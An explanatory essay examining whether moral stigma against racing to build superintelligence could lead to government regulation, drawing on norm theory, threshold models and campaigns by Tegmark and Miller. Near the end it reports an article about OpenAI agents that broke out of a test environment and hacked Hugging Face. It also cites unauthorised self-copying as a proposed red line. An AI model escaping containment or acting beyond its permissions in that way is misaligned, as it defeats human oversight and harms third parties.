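# Can social stigma against racing to build frontier AI bring about government intervention? The argument and its historical analogies

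## What the claim is, and what it would take to show it

In October 2025 the American radio programme The World interviewed Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute had just called for a prohibition on building machines that outthink people at everything, and the host asked whether regulation was still possible. Tegmark gave the example of human cloning. He said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* that somebody could have made a fortune from it, but scientists and the public found the idea disgusting: "It got super stigmatized and eventually banned."

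Those seven words summarise an argument that several campaigners now make about AI. Moral disapproval first makes an activity embarrassing and expensive for the people who engage in it, and governments that had shown little interest then restrict it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued along similar lines. Besides cloning, campaigners cite nuclear tests, biological weapons and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer as precedents. Sceptics doubt that disapproval brought about the restrictions in those cases, or that it could do so against an industry with this much money and this many users.

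Tegmark's sentence describes a ban that followed disapproval, but the argument about AI requires disapproval to cause government intervention. Disapproval may be the whole cause of a ban that follows it, or may play no part. To tell which, one has to know what people mean by stigma and how much a government must do to count as having intervened.

### The race and what the companies are racing toward

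Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Connor Martin's September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the four leading companies. Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. No company wants to slow down without some assurance that its rivals will not take advantage. Financial markets add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell the week the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

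The people who run these companies give other reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that holding back would deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom". Tegmark told The World that chief executives he has known for years are blunter in private, saying that somebody will build the technology anyway and that it is so dangerous that only they can do it safely. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), instead sees a handful of unregulated firms competing for market share and investors' money.

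The effect of shame would depend on why an executive races. One who races to satisfy investors has to care if they start to find racing disreputable, but one who sincerely believes that somebody worse will otherwise get there first can accept the same disapproval and still think racing is right.

Many of the leading companies say that they want to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the call that prompted Tegmark's interview, uses the word for AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". In the online discussion under Tegmark's essay *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an OpenAI researcher objected that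 the word has no agreed definition, and that nobody has agreed on what it would mean to work on superintelligence as distinct from AI in general. Tegmark's essay had already argued that experts can settle the legal wording once the political will exists, as they did with laws against child pornography. That order may be reasonable for a campaign, since people can condemn a thing before they can define it, but a regulator cannot enforce a rule until its terms are defined.

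The term "super intelligence" has recently become another source of confusion. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) reports that President Trump announced at the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would officially call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". US government documents published since then may use the term for any kind of AI.

### Stigma, norm and taboo

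In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", but added that whether an attribute discredits someone depends on what people expect of that person. He quotes a professional criminal who used to look over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone he knew saw him, though a middle-class boy would walk in without a thought.

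In the argument about AI, stigma is shared moral disapproval that attaches to people or firms because of what they do, and makes them lose status, staff, money or allies. People must also know that others share their disapproval. If many people privately dislike something but each thinks that few others mind, those who do it lose nothing. This is why the declared aim of the Statement on Superintelligence was to create "common knowledge" of the opposition, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that everyone else does too.

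Even shared disapproval can fail to influence the people it targets. Goffman described people who bear a stigma but feel no shame, because they hold their own beliefs and think everyone else is wrong. People at an AI laboratory with a strong sense of mission could react the same way.

A norm is a shared expectation about what people, firms or states ought to do, whether or not any law requires it. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), treat stigma as one of the signs by which observers can tell that somebody has broken a norm. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. Nina Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), applied the term to the first use of nuclear weapons and specified that the taboo is the belief about using them, rather than non-use itself. A government that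 refrains from using nuclear weapons only because it fears retaliation is therefore not observing a taboo. Tannenwald also pointed out that this taboo developed without any explicit legal ban on use, so even very strong stigma can exist for decades without the law that comes last in Tegmark's sentence.

People can disapprove of a product, a practice or a person. In Tannenwald's history, one side held that the bomb was morally neutral and that everything depended on how an army used it. The other side held that the weapon was unacceptable in itself, and this view largely won, so that using even a small nuclear bomb on a battlefield came to seem out of the question. But the taboo applies to using nuclear weapons, not to owning them, and the five nuclear powers that the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty recognises kept their weapons and continued preparing to use them.

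The Statement on Superintelligence objects to a practice, the rush to build superintelligence. It begins by praising "innovative AI tools", so someone who uses a chatbot every day could still sign it. Contempt for chatbots would be stigma against a product, and the companies would lose customers. Contempt for the engineers who build frontier systems would be stigma against people, and would affect hiring. A government could respond to any of these, but probably not with the same law. Anger at chatbots in schools, for example, gives a legislature no particular reason to limit the training of new models.

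### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful international norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. They name a problem and dramatise it, usually with an organisation's support. They may have to behave badly on purpose, because they want to change what counts as proper behaviour. The suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences and broke the windows of government buildings.

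If enough states adopt a norm, a norm cascade follows, in which others adopt it faster because so many already have. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that it also depends on which states have. During the cascade, states press each other to conform through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions. Governments comply because they want legitimacy or want to belong, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, few now debate whether women should vote.

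Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then much faster. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote, and none did so without strong pressure from campaigners at home. In the next twenty years about forty-eight more countries followed, including some with no domestic pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink give little basis for placing the campaign against racing on this curve. Many new norms never reach the tipping point, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and cannot predict when it will. Many of the people who organised for women's suffrage also organised an international campaign against alcohol. That campaign was powerful but never reached the tipping point, and an observer in 1900 would have had trouble predicting that only suffrage would.

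Their account also complicates Tegmark's order of events. They argue that in most cases, though not for suffrage, a new norm has to enter specific international rules before it can cascade, because written rules define what counts as a violation and help states coordinate penalties. If they are right, a ban causes some of the revulsion people feel toward the banned activity. How people feel about human cloning or germ warfare today would then be poor evidence of how they felt when governments decided to ban them.

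### What counts as government intervention

Government responses to a worrying technology differ greatly in how much they require of a developer, so it helps to rank them from least to most demanding.

| Rung | What the government does | What it can do to a developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Declares a concern, or asks firms for voluntary promises | Criticise it |
| Disclosure duty | Requires firms to publish safety plans or report incidents | Penalise silence or false reports, while the AI system stays lawful |
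| Mandatory testing or licensing | Requires a passed test or a permit | Keep the system off the market |
| Limit or pause | Caps the speed or scale of development, or halts it for a time | Punish work beyond the cap or during the halt |
| Prohibition | Forbids the activity with no fixed end date | Punish any work of that kind |

A binding intervention is a law, treaty or order that developers must obey and that carries penalties, so the lowest rung never qualifies. Some American states have reached the next rung. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law has been studied closely the longest. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examined it a year after it passed and treated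 the state's choices in carrying it out as important well beyond California.

Most of the argument in late 2026 concerns the rungs above disclosure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation that would cover several of them: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". So a company head can ask for government limits on AI while opposing what Tegmark asks for. Amodei's measures are still proposals, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception for them outside Anthropic.

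The Statement on Superintelligence belongs at the top of the ladder by its wording, because it calls for a prohibition that governments should not lift before there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Yet Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it only asked for adequate safety measures. Tegmark compares the rules he wants to those for medicines, which must pass clinical trials before companies may sell them. That sounds more like licensing, although a licence would work as a ban for as long as no one knew how to earn it.

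Anyone who says that stigma will bring about "government intervention" therefore has to specify how strong an intervention they mean. Anyone who argues from the cloning comparison is predicting a prohibition, so a disclosure law would not confirm their prediction, even if it resulted entirely from public anger. Likewise, evidence that no prohibition is coming would not show that stigma achieves nothing.

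### Four questions for every historical case

Campaigners tend to choose their precedents from technologies that governments restricted. This makes stigma look more effective than it has been, because it leaves out practices that people loudly condemned but continued, such as drinking alcohol. A fair test has to include these failures and ask the same questions about each case.

1. Did disapproval come before the decision? It is easy to argue in a circle here, by taking the ban as proof of the stigma and the stigma as the explanation of the ban. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and suggest looking at how people justify themselves. When American officials felt obliged to explain why they still needed landmines in South Korea, that was evidence of a norm against landmines, even though the mines stayed where they were.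 For a ban, the useful evidence is of the same sort and dates from before the decision: polls, protests, scientists who refused to take part.

2. What other causes were present? A government may give up a weapon because its generals see little use for it, or a chemical because industry has found a substitute. Tannenwald's study shows how much work it takes to separate such causes. She credits the nuclear taboo to a worldwide protest movement and to states without the bomb, but also to Cold War power politics. Her case for the campaigners rests partly on dates, since the stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo had already begun to form. It rests too on the fact that the American government resisted the taboo for years. Disapproval that prevails against the interests of a powerful government is much better evidence than disapproval that pushes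 at an open door.

3. Did the rule bind the leading actors? The United States refused to sign the landmine treaty, and the norm cascaded regardless. Petrova, who studied the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, found that the United States, Russia and China had opposed both, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off. That is encouraging for a campaign whose goal is fewer mines in the countries that do sign. It is less so for AI, where a few companies do most of the frontier work. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For a limit on frontier AI, the United States is plainly such a state, and China very probably is.

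4. Did it end the activity, or move it? Work that becomes illegal or shameful in one place can go abroad, or carry on out of sight. The OpenAI researcher who answered Tegmark expected exactly this of a prohibition on superintelligence: companies or nations would develop it in secret, which the researcher thought terrible for safety. An activity can also survive under another description, or give way to a different method with the same risks. A rule that only moves the work may still buy time, if the new place has less money or fewer skilled people. But it has not done what Tegmark says happened to cloning, where the number of human clones one meets on the street is zero.

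## The case that stigma comes first and law follows

Geoffrey Miller gave the argument its fullest form in a May 2023 essay for a contest on how likely it was that anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Forecasters usually judge how hard the engineering is and assume that money and talent will keep coming. Miller thought this supply was fragile because it depends on people who care what others think of them. If enough of the public came to see AI research as evil, engineers and investors would leave, and AGI would arrive much later.

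Miller thought hostile public feeling could slow AI more than even very strict global regulation. In his account, stigma causes much of the slowdown without any government involvement, and law is only one of the ways it slows the industry. His essay was a forecast, and in it he declined to say whether a backlash would be good or bad, but by 2025 he was calling for one.

### What would start a backlash

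Miller thought campaigners could build disapproval on a fear of artificial minds that novels and films have taught people since *Frankenstein* (1818). In his view, it would only take events in the news to connect that fear to real companies, and he expected those events to involve jobs, sex or violence.

Language models threatened office work before manual work, so lawyers, journalists and programmers might be among the first to lose their jobs. They tend to be politically active and quick to take up moral causes online, and unemployment would give them time to organise. Sexual uses of AI would disgust people as different as conservative Christians and feminists. Miller's examples were deepfake pornography, chatbots that imitate a neighbour or a former lover, and robots with children's bodies. He also feared violence, less from engineers' mistakes than from criminals and terrorists, who might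 hack self-driving cars or use drones to kill a head of state. The industry would disown each case, but the public might notice that AI was involved in all of them.

Very little of this anger would be about superintelligence. Someone horrified by a deepfake may want a law against deepfakes and have no opinion about how companies train frontier models. Miller's answer was that moral disgust spreads by contagion to whatever is near a disgusting thing, so a scandal about sex robots could damage a laboratory that had never built one. However, he gave no example of disgust at a product spreading to the research behind it. One of his own precedents is evidence against this, since the First World War made people abhor mustard gas but did not turn them against chemistry.

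### Four chokepoints

Miller named four things that a backlash could cut off: talent, funding, suppliers and the freedom to operate under the law.

Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to high pay and admiration. People who study subjects such as sex differences or the genetics of behaviour have faced hostility for decades, and those who remain have learned to withstand it, but AI researchers have had no such practice. They can also leave easily, since their skills are valuable in cybersecurity or computer games, and he expected most of them to leave once friends and family found their work shameful. But his comparison also shows that a field can survive strong disapproval if enough stubborn people stay.

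Investors would feel similar pressure. Many already avoid weapons, tobacco and gambling, and funds with ethical criteria could add AI to the list. Miller paid special attention to the offices that manage rich families' fortunes, because they plan for the families' grandchildren and might balk at a technology that could kill them. He also expected the stigma to spread to parent companies. A small AI laboratory might depress the share price of a corporation the size of Google or Microsoft, and the corporation would then have to sell the laboratory or close it.

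The stigma would then spread to the firms that supply AI companies with chips, cloud computing, office space, banking and legal advice. Each would have to decide whether AI customers were worth the damage to its reputation. This pressure could be powerful if a single indispensable supplier withdrew. But a supplier that earns much of its income from AI has as much reason to resist the stigma as its customers do, and Miller did not discuss that.

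He claimed that global regulation of AI is feasible if there is global stigma and probably impossible without it. He argued that legislators from rival parties seldom agree to restrict something the public does not already condemn. He also argued that stigma would help with enforcement, because no government can watch every computer, but if most people thought AGI research was evil, they would report colleagues and relatives who took part in it. In 2025 he added that police officers and soldiers would not use force against developers unless they believed the rule was morally right. He also suggested that prosecutors might not need new legislation, because they could apply existing laws against reckless endangerment.

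Miller's "probably impossible" seems too strong for milder forms of intervention. Tegmark has pointed out that aircraft, medicines and restaurants all have to meet binding safety standards, and governments did not need a stigma against pilots or cooks before imposing those standards. Miller's claim is more plausible for a worldwide halt to AGI research, which would eliminate an entire line of business and require people in every major country to cooperate in enforcing it.

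### Condemning the people as well as the work

Miller's 2025 plea was a reply to Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had urged people worried about AI to state their technical views more bravely. Miller wanted them to state their moral views too. He said they should denounce as evil the people who lead the AGI industry, work in it, fund it and lobby for it. He included the companies' safety researchers, whose work he considered public relations.

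Miller was angry, but he also had an argument for this. Most people cannot assess a technical claim about extinction, so they watch how the person making it behaves. A parent who believed someone was endangering their children would denounce that person and look for allies. If experts say a company may kill everyone but treat its staff as respected colleagues, he thinks the public will reasonably conclude that the experts do not mean it.

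He blamed this politeness on friendship. Many of the people who worry most about AI share houses, schools and intellectual tastes with the people who build it, and see them as part of their own tribe. Some belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid attention to AI risk. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar complaint and wants humanists to lead the opposition instead.

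Under Miller's proposal, campaigners would end the ostracism and welcome back anyone who left the industry, told the public what they had seen and joined the campaign. That gives shame a practical purpose, because these former employees bring information with them. It also depends on employees valuing the campaigners' good opinion, when many have friends and colleagues who approve of their work.

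### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark mainly targets a practice, and his first step was to divide a community that had seemed united. In an October 2025 essay, he sorted people concerned with AI safety into two camps. The first thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or a lack of regulation, so its own company or country should build it first and safely. The second thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark found that the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments while the second tends to prefer binding standards, and that most people in power had not noticed the difference and asked him only whether he was for or against AI.

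In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This earlier declaration had helped to blur the line between the two camps, since people in either could agree with it and carry on with their work. The Future of Life Institute also asked that year for a pause in the development of powerful models, and Otto, the editor of the news site CyberScoop, noted that the leading companies did not heed it.

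The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence was harder for the first camp to sign, because it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which that camp wants to build first. Tegmark offered it to the chief executive of every American frontier company, and none of them signed. A refusal was nearly as useful to him as a signature, because it showed which camp the company was in.

The Future of Life Institute published the statement on 22 October 2025, and Fortune (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The political range was unusual, with Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signing alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a retired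 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By June 2026 the institute was reporting 134,015 signatures.

This breadth helps create common knowledge. A Republican who sees Bannon's name can infer that opposing superintelligence will not mark him as a liberal, and Rice's name can similarly reassure a Democrat. But most of the famous signatories, such as actors and bishops, did not give up a salary by signing, so their names are poor evidence of how people inside the companies would act.

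The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current course of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people who reject the status quo or have no opinion on it may want many different things. The 64% is still a majority, and a campaign that depends on people knowing what others think has a particular reason to report the numbers accurately.

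### A call without shaming

A month before the statement, another group presented a broader request, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. The French Center for AI Safety initiated it with two partner organisations, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of government or state. It urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never do with them. The organisers gave examples, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission, but left the final list to scientists and diplomats.

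Unlike Tegmark's statement, it attracted signatures from senior people in the industry, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's chief information security officer and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. The wording made this easier. The organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control and left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations they approached would not have signed a text that contained it. They also presented common rules as a way to keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones.

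The organisers cite many of the same precedents as Tegmark, including the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and the United Nations declaration on cloning. But they argue that rival governments signed because each had an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross borders, not out of disgust. They call such cooperation the most rational form of national self-interest. If they are right, the precedents show that governments can agree on a dangerous technology, but don't support the idea that shame makes them agree.

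The call also sets a date, so outsiders can check its progress. The organisers asked for an agreement, but for late 2026 they planned only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to begin them. In September 2026, Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (*Statement*, 2026).

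### How private doubts become public

Miller and Tegmark both think that disapproval of the race is more common than it looks. Disapproval has an effect only if people express it, and many will wait until others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) worked out what can happen when people in a group all watch one another in this way.

Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to also cover strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

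Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

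| Round | People rioting, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | People rioting, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would nevertheless describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens.

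Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), because the next round's participants are exactly the people whose thresholds are met by the current turnout. The process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. Predicting the outcome therefore requires the full distribution of thresholds, not just the average.

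If speaking out against the race works like this, a poll cannot show whether a cascade is coming. Employees at two companies could have almost the same doubts, yet one company could see an open revolt and the other a single resignation. Staff who stayed silent at the second company might still be unhappy, and some who joined the revolt at the first might have only weak objections, since the last to join would have needed 99 others to go first.

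It also matters whose objections people notice. An engineer may ignore 134,000 strangers on a petition but pay close attention to the six people on her team. Public campaigns mostly increase the number of outsiders who object, while she may be waiting for her colleagues to object.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made the model less fragile in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. They observed that Granovetter's people are implausibly exact, since each will wait forever for the right number and then act at once. They ran simulations in which people sometimes act a little early or late, or drop out again. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group now taking part, that person's chance of taking part is 1/(1 + e^(m(T−L))), where a smaller m means more randomness. When m is 0.2, one of the values they used, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45%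 chance of joining in each round, so the gap that stopped Granovetter's second crowd is hardly an obstacle. Someone with a threshold of 50 in the same position has a chance of about 1 in 18,000.

Much of the unpredictability disappeared in these simulations, and what happened depended more on how strongly the group wanted the outcome. A little randomness could start a cascade in a group with too few instigators. So if the people who could slow the race object to it, the campaigners' movement would not fail for lack of one person. If most of them have high thresholds, chance is much less likely to help. Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI researchers, so the model cannot be used to tell which situation the campaigners are in.

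### What people hide

The economist Timur Kuran studied one reason the public mood can mislead, which he called preference falsification. People misstate what they want because answering honestly would harm them in some way. Under a repressive government, almost everybody may pretend to be loyal, and each person takes the others' pretence as a reason to keep pretending. When a few people stop, honesty becomes safer for the next few. Macy and Evtushenko list Kuran's work among the explanations for why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many observers.

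Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he had not feared the effect on his career. Tegmark then invited employees to promise him privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did, say five or ten. This is a direct attempt to solve Granovetter's problem. In the second crowd nobody follows the instigator, but if all 100 people made such promises, an organiser could see that every condition would be met if they all acted together.

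The OpenAI researcher who replied to Tegmark doubted that fear explained the missing signatures. He did not expect anyone at the company to suffer for signing. Some of his colleagues had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and as far as he knew none of them had faced hostility. He had not signed the superintelligence statement because he disagreed with it. The evidence is therefore one man's testimony on each side, and no one has confidentially surveyed frontier employees about what they would sign if it were safe.

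There is better evidence that many researchers are worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so the survey is weak evidence of what staff at frontier laboratories think.

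People can also worry about AI without disapproving of building it. Members of Tegmark's first camp think that AI could kill everyone, and regard that as a reason to build it themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said this openly, so a campaign to reveal private doubts would add nothing in his case. People who share his estimate and still work on frontier AI would have to change their minds about whether racing is justified, and common knowledge of the danger would not make them do so.

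Stigma can itself lead people to falsify their preferences. If defending AI research became embarrassing, people who approved of it would start to keep quiet or pretend to object. Politicians might then respond to the apparent consensus, which would help the campaign while that consensus lasted. But a norm that many people only pretend to support can collapse as suddenly as the governments in Kuran's examples did.

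### From lost status to a new law

The advocates expect AI work to lose prestige once disapproval is public. Miller argues for this from moral psychology and history, crediting stigma with a central role in almost every successful movement for moral progress, including those against slavery and for women's rights. Neither he nor Tegmark measures how the standing of AI researchers has changed. Experiments on social norms are relevant to whether it could change, but they seldom involve people with as much to gain from staying in their field as AI researchers have.

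A drop in prestige should make staff and capital more expensive, because people want compensation for doing something that others despise. Companies can respond by paying more. Miller himself accuses the heads of the leading laboratories of paying researchers so much, sometimes millions of dollars a year, that they ignore their qualms. If money can already overcome a bad conscience, then stigma will stop these laboratories only if it raises their costs beyond what some of the best-funded companies in the world can pay. They can absorb a smaller increase, though it could still hurt smaller developers.

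In November 2026 campaigners applied Miller's idea of a funding chokepoint by trying to influence investors directly. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which they timed to Anthropic's public offering, says the company warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. Tegmark signed, and said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that prospective investors should ask whether the return was "worth risking the lives of their loved ones". He did not name any investor who had pulled out.

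The list of signatories complicates the message. It includes Soares and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, but also Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known, under the name Beff Jezos, for urging faster AI development. Verdon presumably has no moral objection to racing. People with such different views can all condemn hypocrisy, but a company can stop being hypocritical by dropping its safety talk and racing as before. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, instead asked Anthropic to stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and press for binding laws to make its competitors stop too.

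The next step, in which insiders leave and speak out, happened in 2026. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that a researcher had quit Anthropic, warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Thompson (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the news reached the top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage and that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new AI safety rules.

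This is some of the best evidence the advocates have, because the defection and the political response came within days of each other, but it supports only part of the chain. The researcher left out of fear of what AI might do, and neither account suggests that friends or strangers had made the job shameful. Concern was also rising because of a widely read August article, which Thompson describes, about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. A frightening incident and a credible witness may be enough to move politicians even if nobody feels any stigma.

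Advocates argue that politicians will act once they see that the issue is safe for them. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), the former British defence secretary Des Browne, who had signed the 2025 statement, proposed that Britain prohibit the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then gather a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He cited scientists' warnings and his own experience of nuclear risk. Browne was retiring from the House of Lords when he wrote it and faced no election. His support shows that a senior politician can be persuaded, but support from a minister who still has a career to protect would be better evidence that the issue is politically safe.

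Finally, a law is supposed to entrench the norm and give people who dislike AI research another reason to condemn those who continue it. Miller holds that stigma and law strengthen each other, and that the process can also reverse. In the United States, the stigma on cannabis has faded since the 1960s, and many states have gone on to legalize recreational use.

Tegmark's plan to build political will first and settle the legal wording later assumes that stigma starts the process. Under Miller's idea of mutual reinforcement, law could also come first. A legislature could pass an AI law for an ordinary reason, such as protecting children from chatbots, and people might begin to think worse of the companies that broke it. That stigma could then help bring about a stricter law.

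## The case that stigma would fail or do harm

Some of Miller's critics doubt that disapproval of AI could grow strong enough to produce a law. Others think it might, but expect the law, or the hostility behind it, to make AI more dangerous.

### How strong the stigma would have to be

After Miller published his 2023 essay, a critic named Micah told him online that he had underestimated how strong the stigma would need to be. Micah agreed that outrage can spread quickly, but cryptocurrency and the gene-editing tool CRISPR both caused outrage, and large communities kept working with them. Micah thought the stigma would have to be about as strong as the one on incest to hold back AI, so that people would struggle to find anyone willing even to discuss the subject.

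Micah's main example was pornography, an industry that is huge and employs plenty of talented people even though many people look down on it. Miller replied that a few performers and a small crew can shoot a video with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment, whereas an AI developer needs large investments, cloud computing and skilled engineers. Micah answered that Pornhub, which distributes such videos, had about 150 employees, half of them software engineers, and guessed that a company of that size could build AGI.

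The cost of frontier AI makes that guess look doubtful. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) put the cost of computing power for many frontier applications at around $100 million. A developer that needs so much money depends on outsiders, as Miller said. But investors provide it because they expect large returns, which gives them a strong reason to ignore the stigma.

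A reply to Miller's essay, *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed by …*, predicts that AI's short-term benefits will defeat coordinated action even if the backlash is large. It suggests that a backlash may have slowed nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering, although few people shun nuclear scientists or geneticists. If that is right, public opposition can slow a technology without stigmatizing its researchers, and Miller's campaign against the researchers may be unnecessary.

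### When the rewards outweigh the shame

Emery-Xu and colleagues asked how well a profession can restrain its own members. Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The scientists had paused the research beforehand, and they relied mainly on professional approval and disapproval to enforce the new rules. But they always meant the pause to be temporary, and they were the people most determined to end it. Professional disapproval also has little effect on people who work outside the profession's social circles or whose rewards come from elsewhere, and it did not prevent the birth of gene-edited babies.

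Whether a norm holds depends on what people gain by breaking it. When companies only need to agree on a common standard, none of them gains much by departing from it. In a prisoner's dilemma like the AI race, stigma has to cost a company more than racing earns to deter it. Suppose racing is worth $10 billion to a company, and stigma costs it $3 billion in higher salaries and lost customers. The company will still race, because doing so leaves it $7 billion ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring companies so much profit, and states so much power, that social penalties will be too weak to stop them.

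Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that professional norms would survive a serious conflict between countries. On May Day 1914, workers in Vienna marched for peace, bread and freedom, and on 1 August many of the same people marched to call for the death of all Serbs. Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI researchers would probably side with their own countries. Thousands of Google employees did protest when the company joined a Pentagon programme that could have improved drone strikes. Google let the project lapse, but neither the company's survival nor the country's depended on it.

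Governments might refuse to restrict AI even if the public firmly opposed it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

### Writing the ban

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a law against superintelligence would also ban useful systems. He argued this in *Superintelligence*, a debate with Tegmark on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in late 2025. Ball imagined a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science and reasons about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could be quite safe, but many definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He predicted that legislators would in practice allow the next generation of models and ban the one after that because it seemed too scary.

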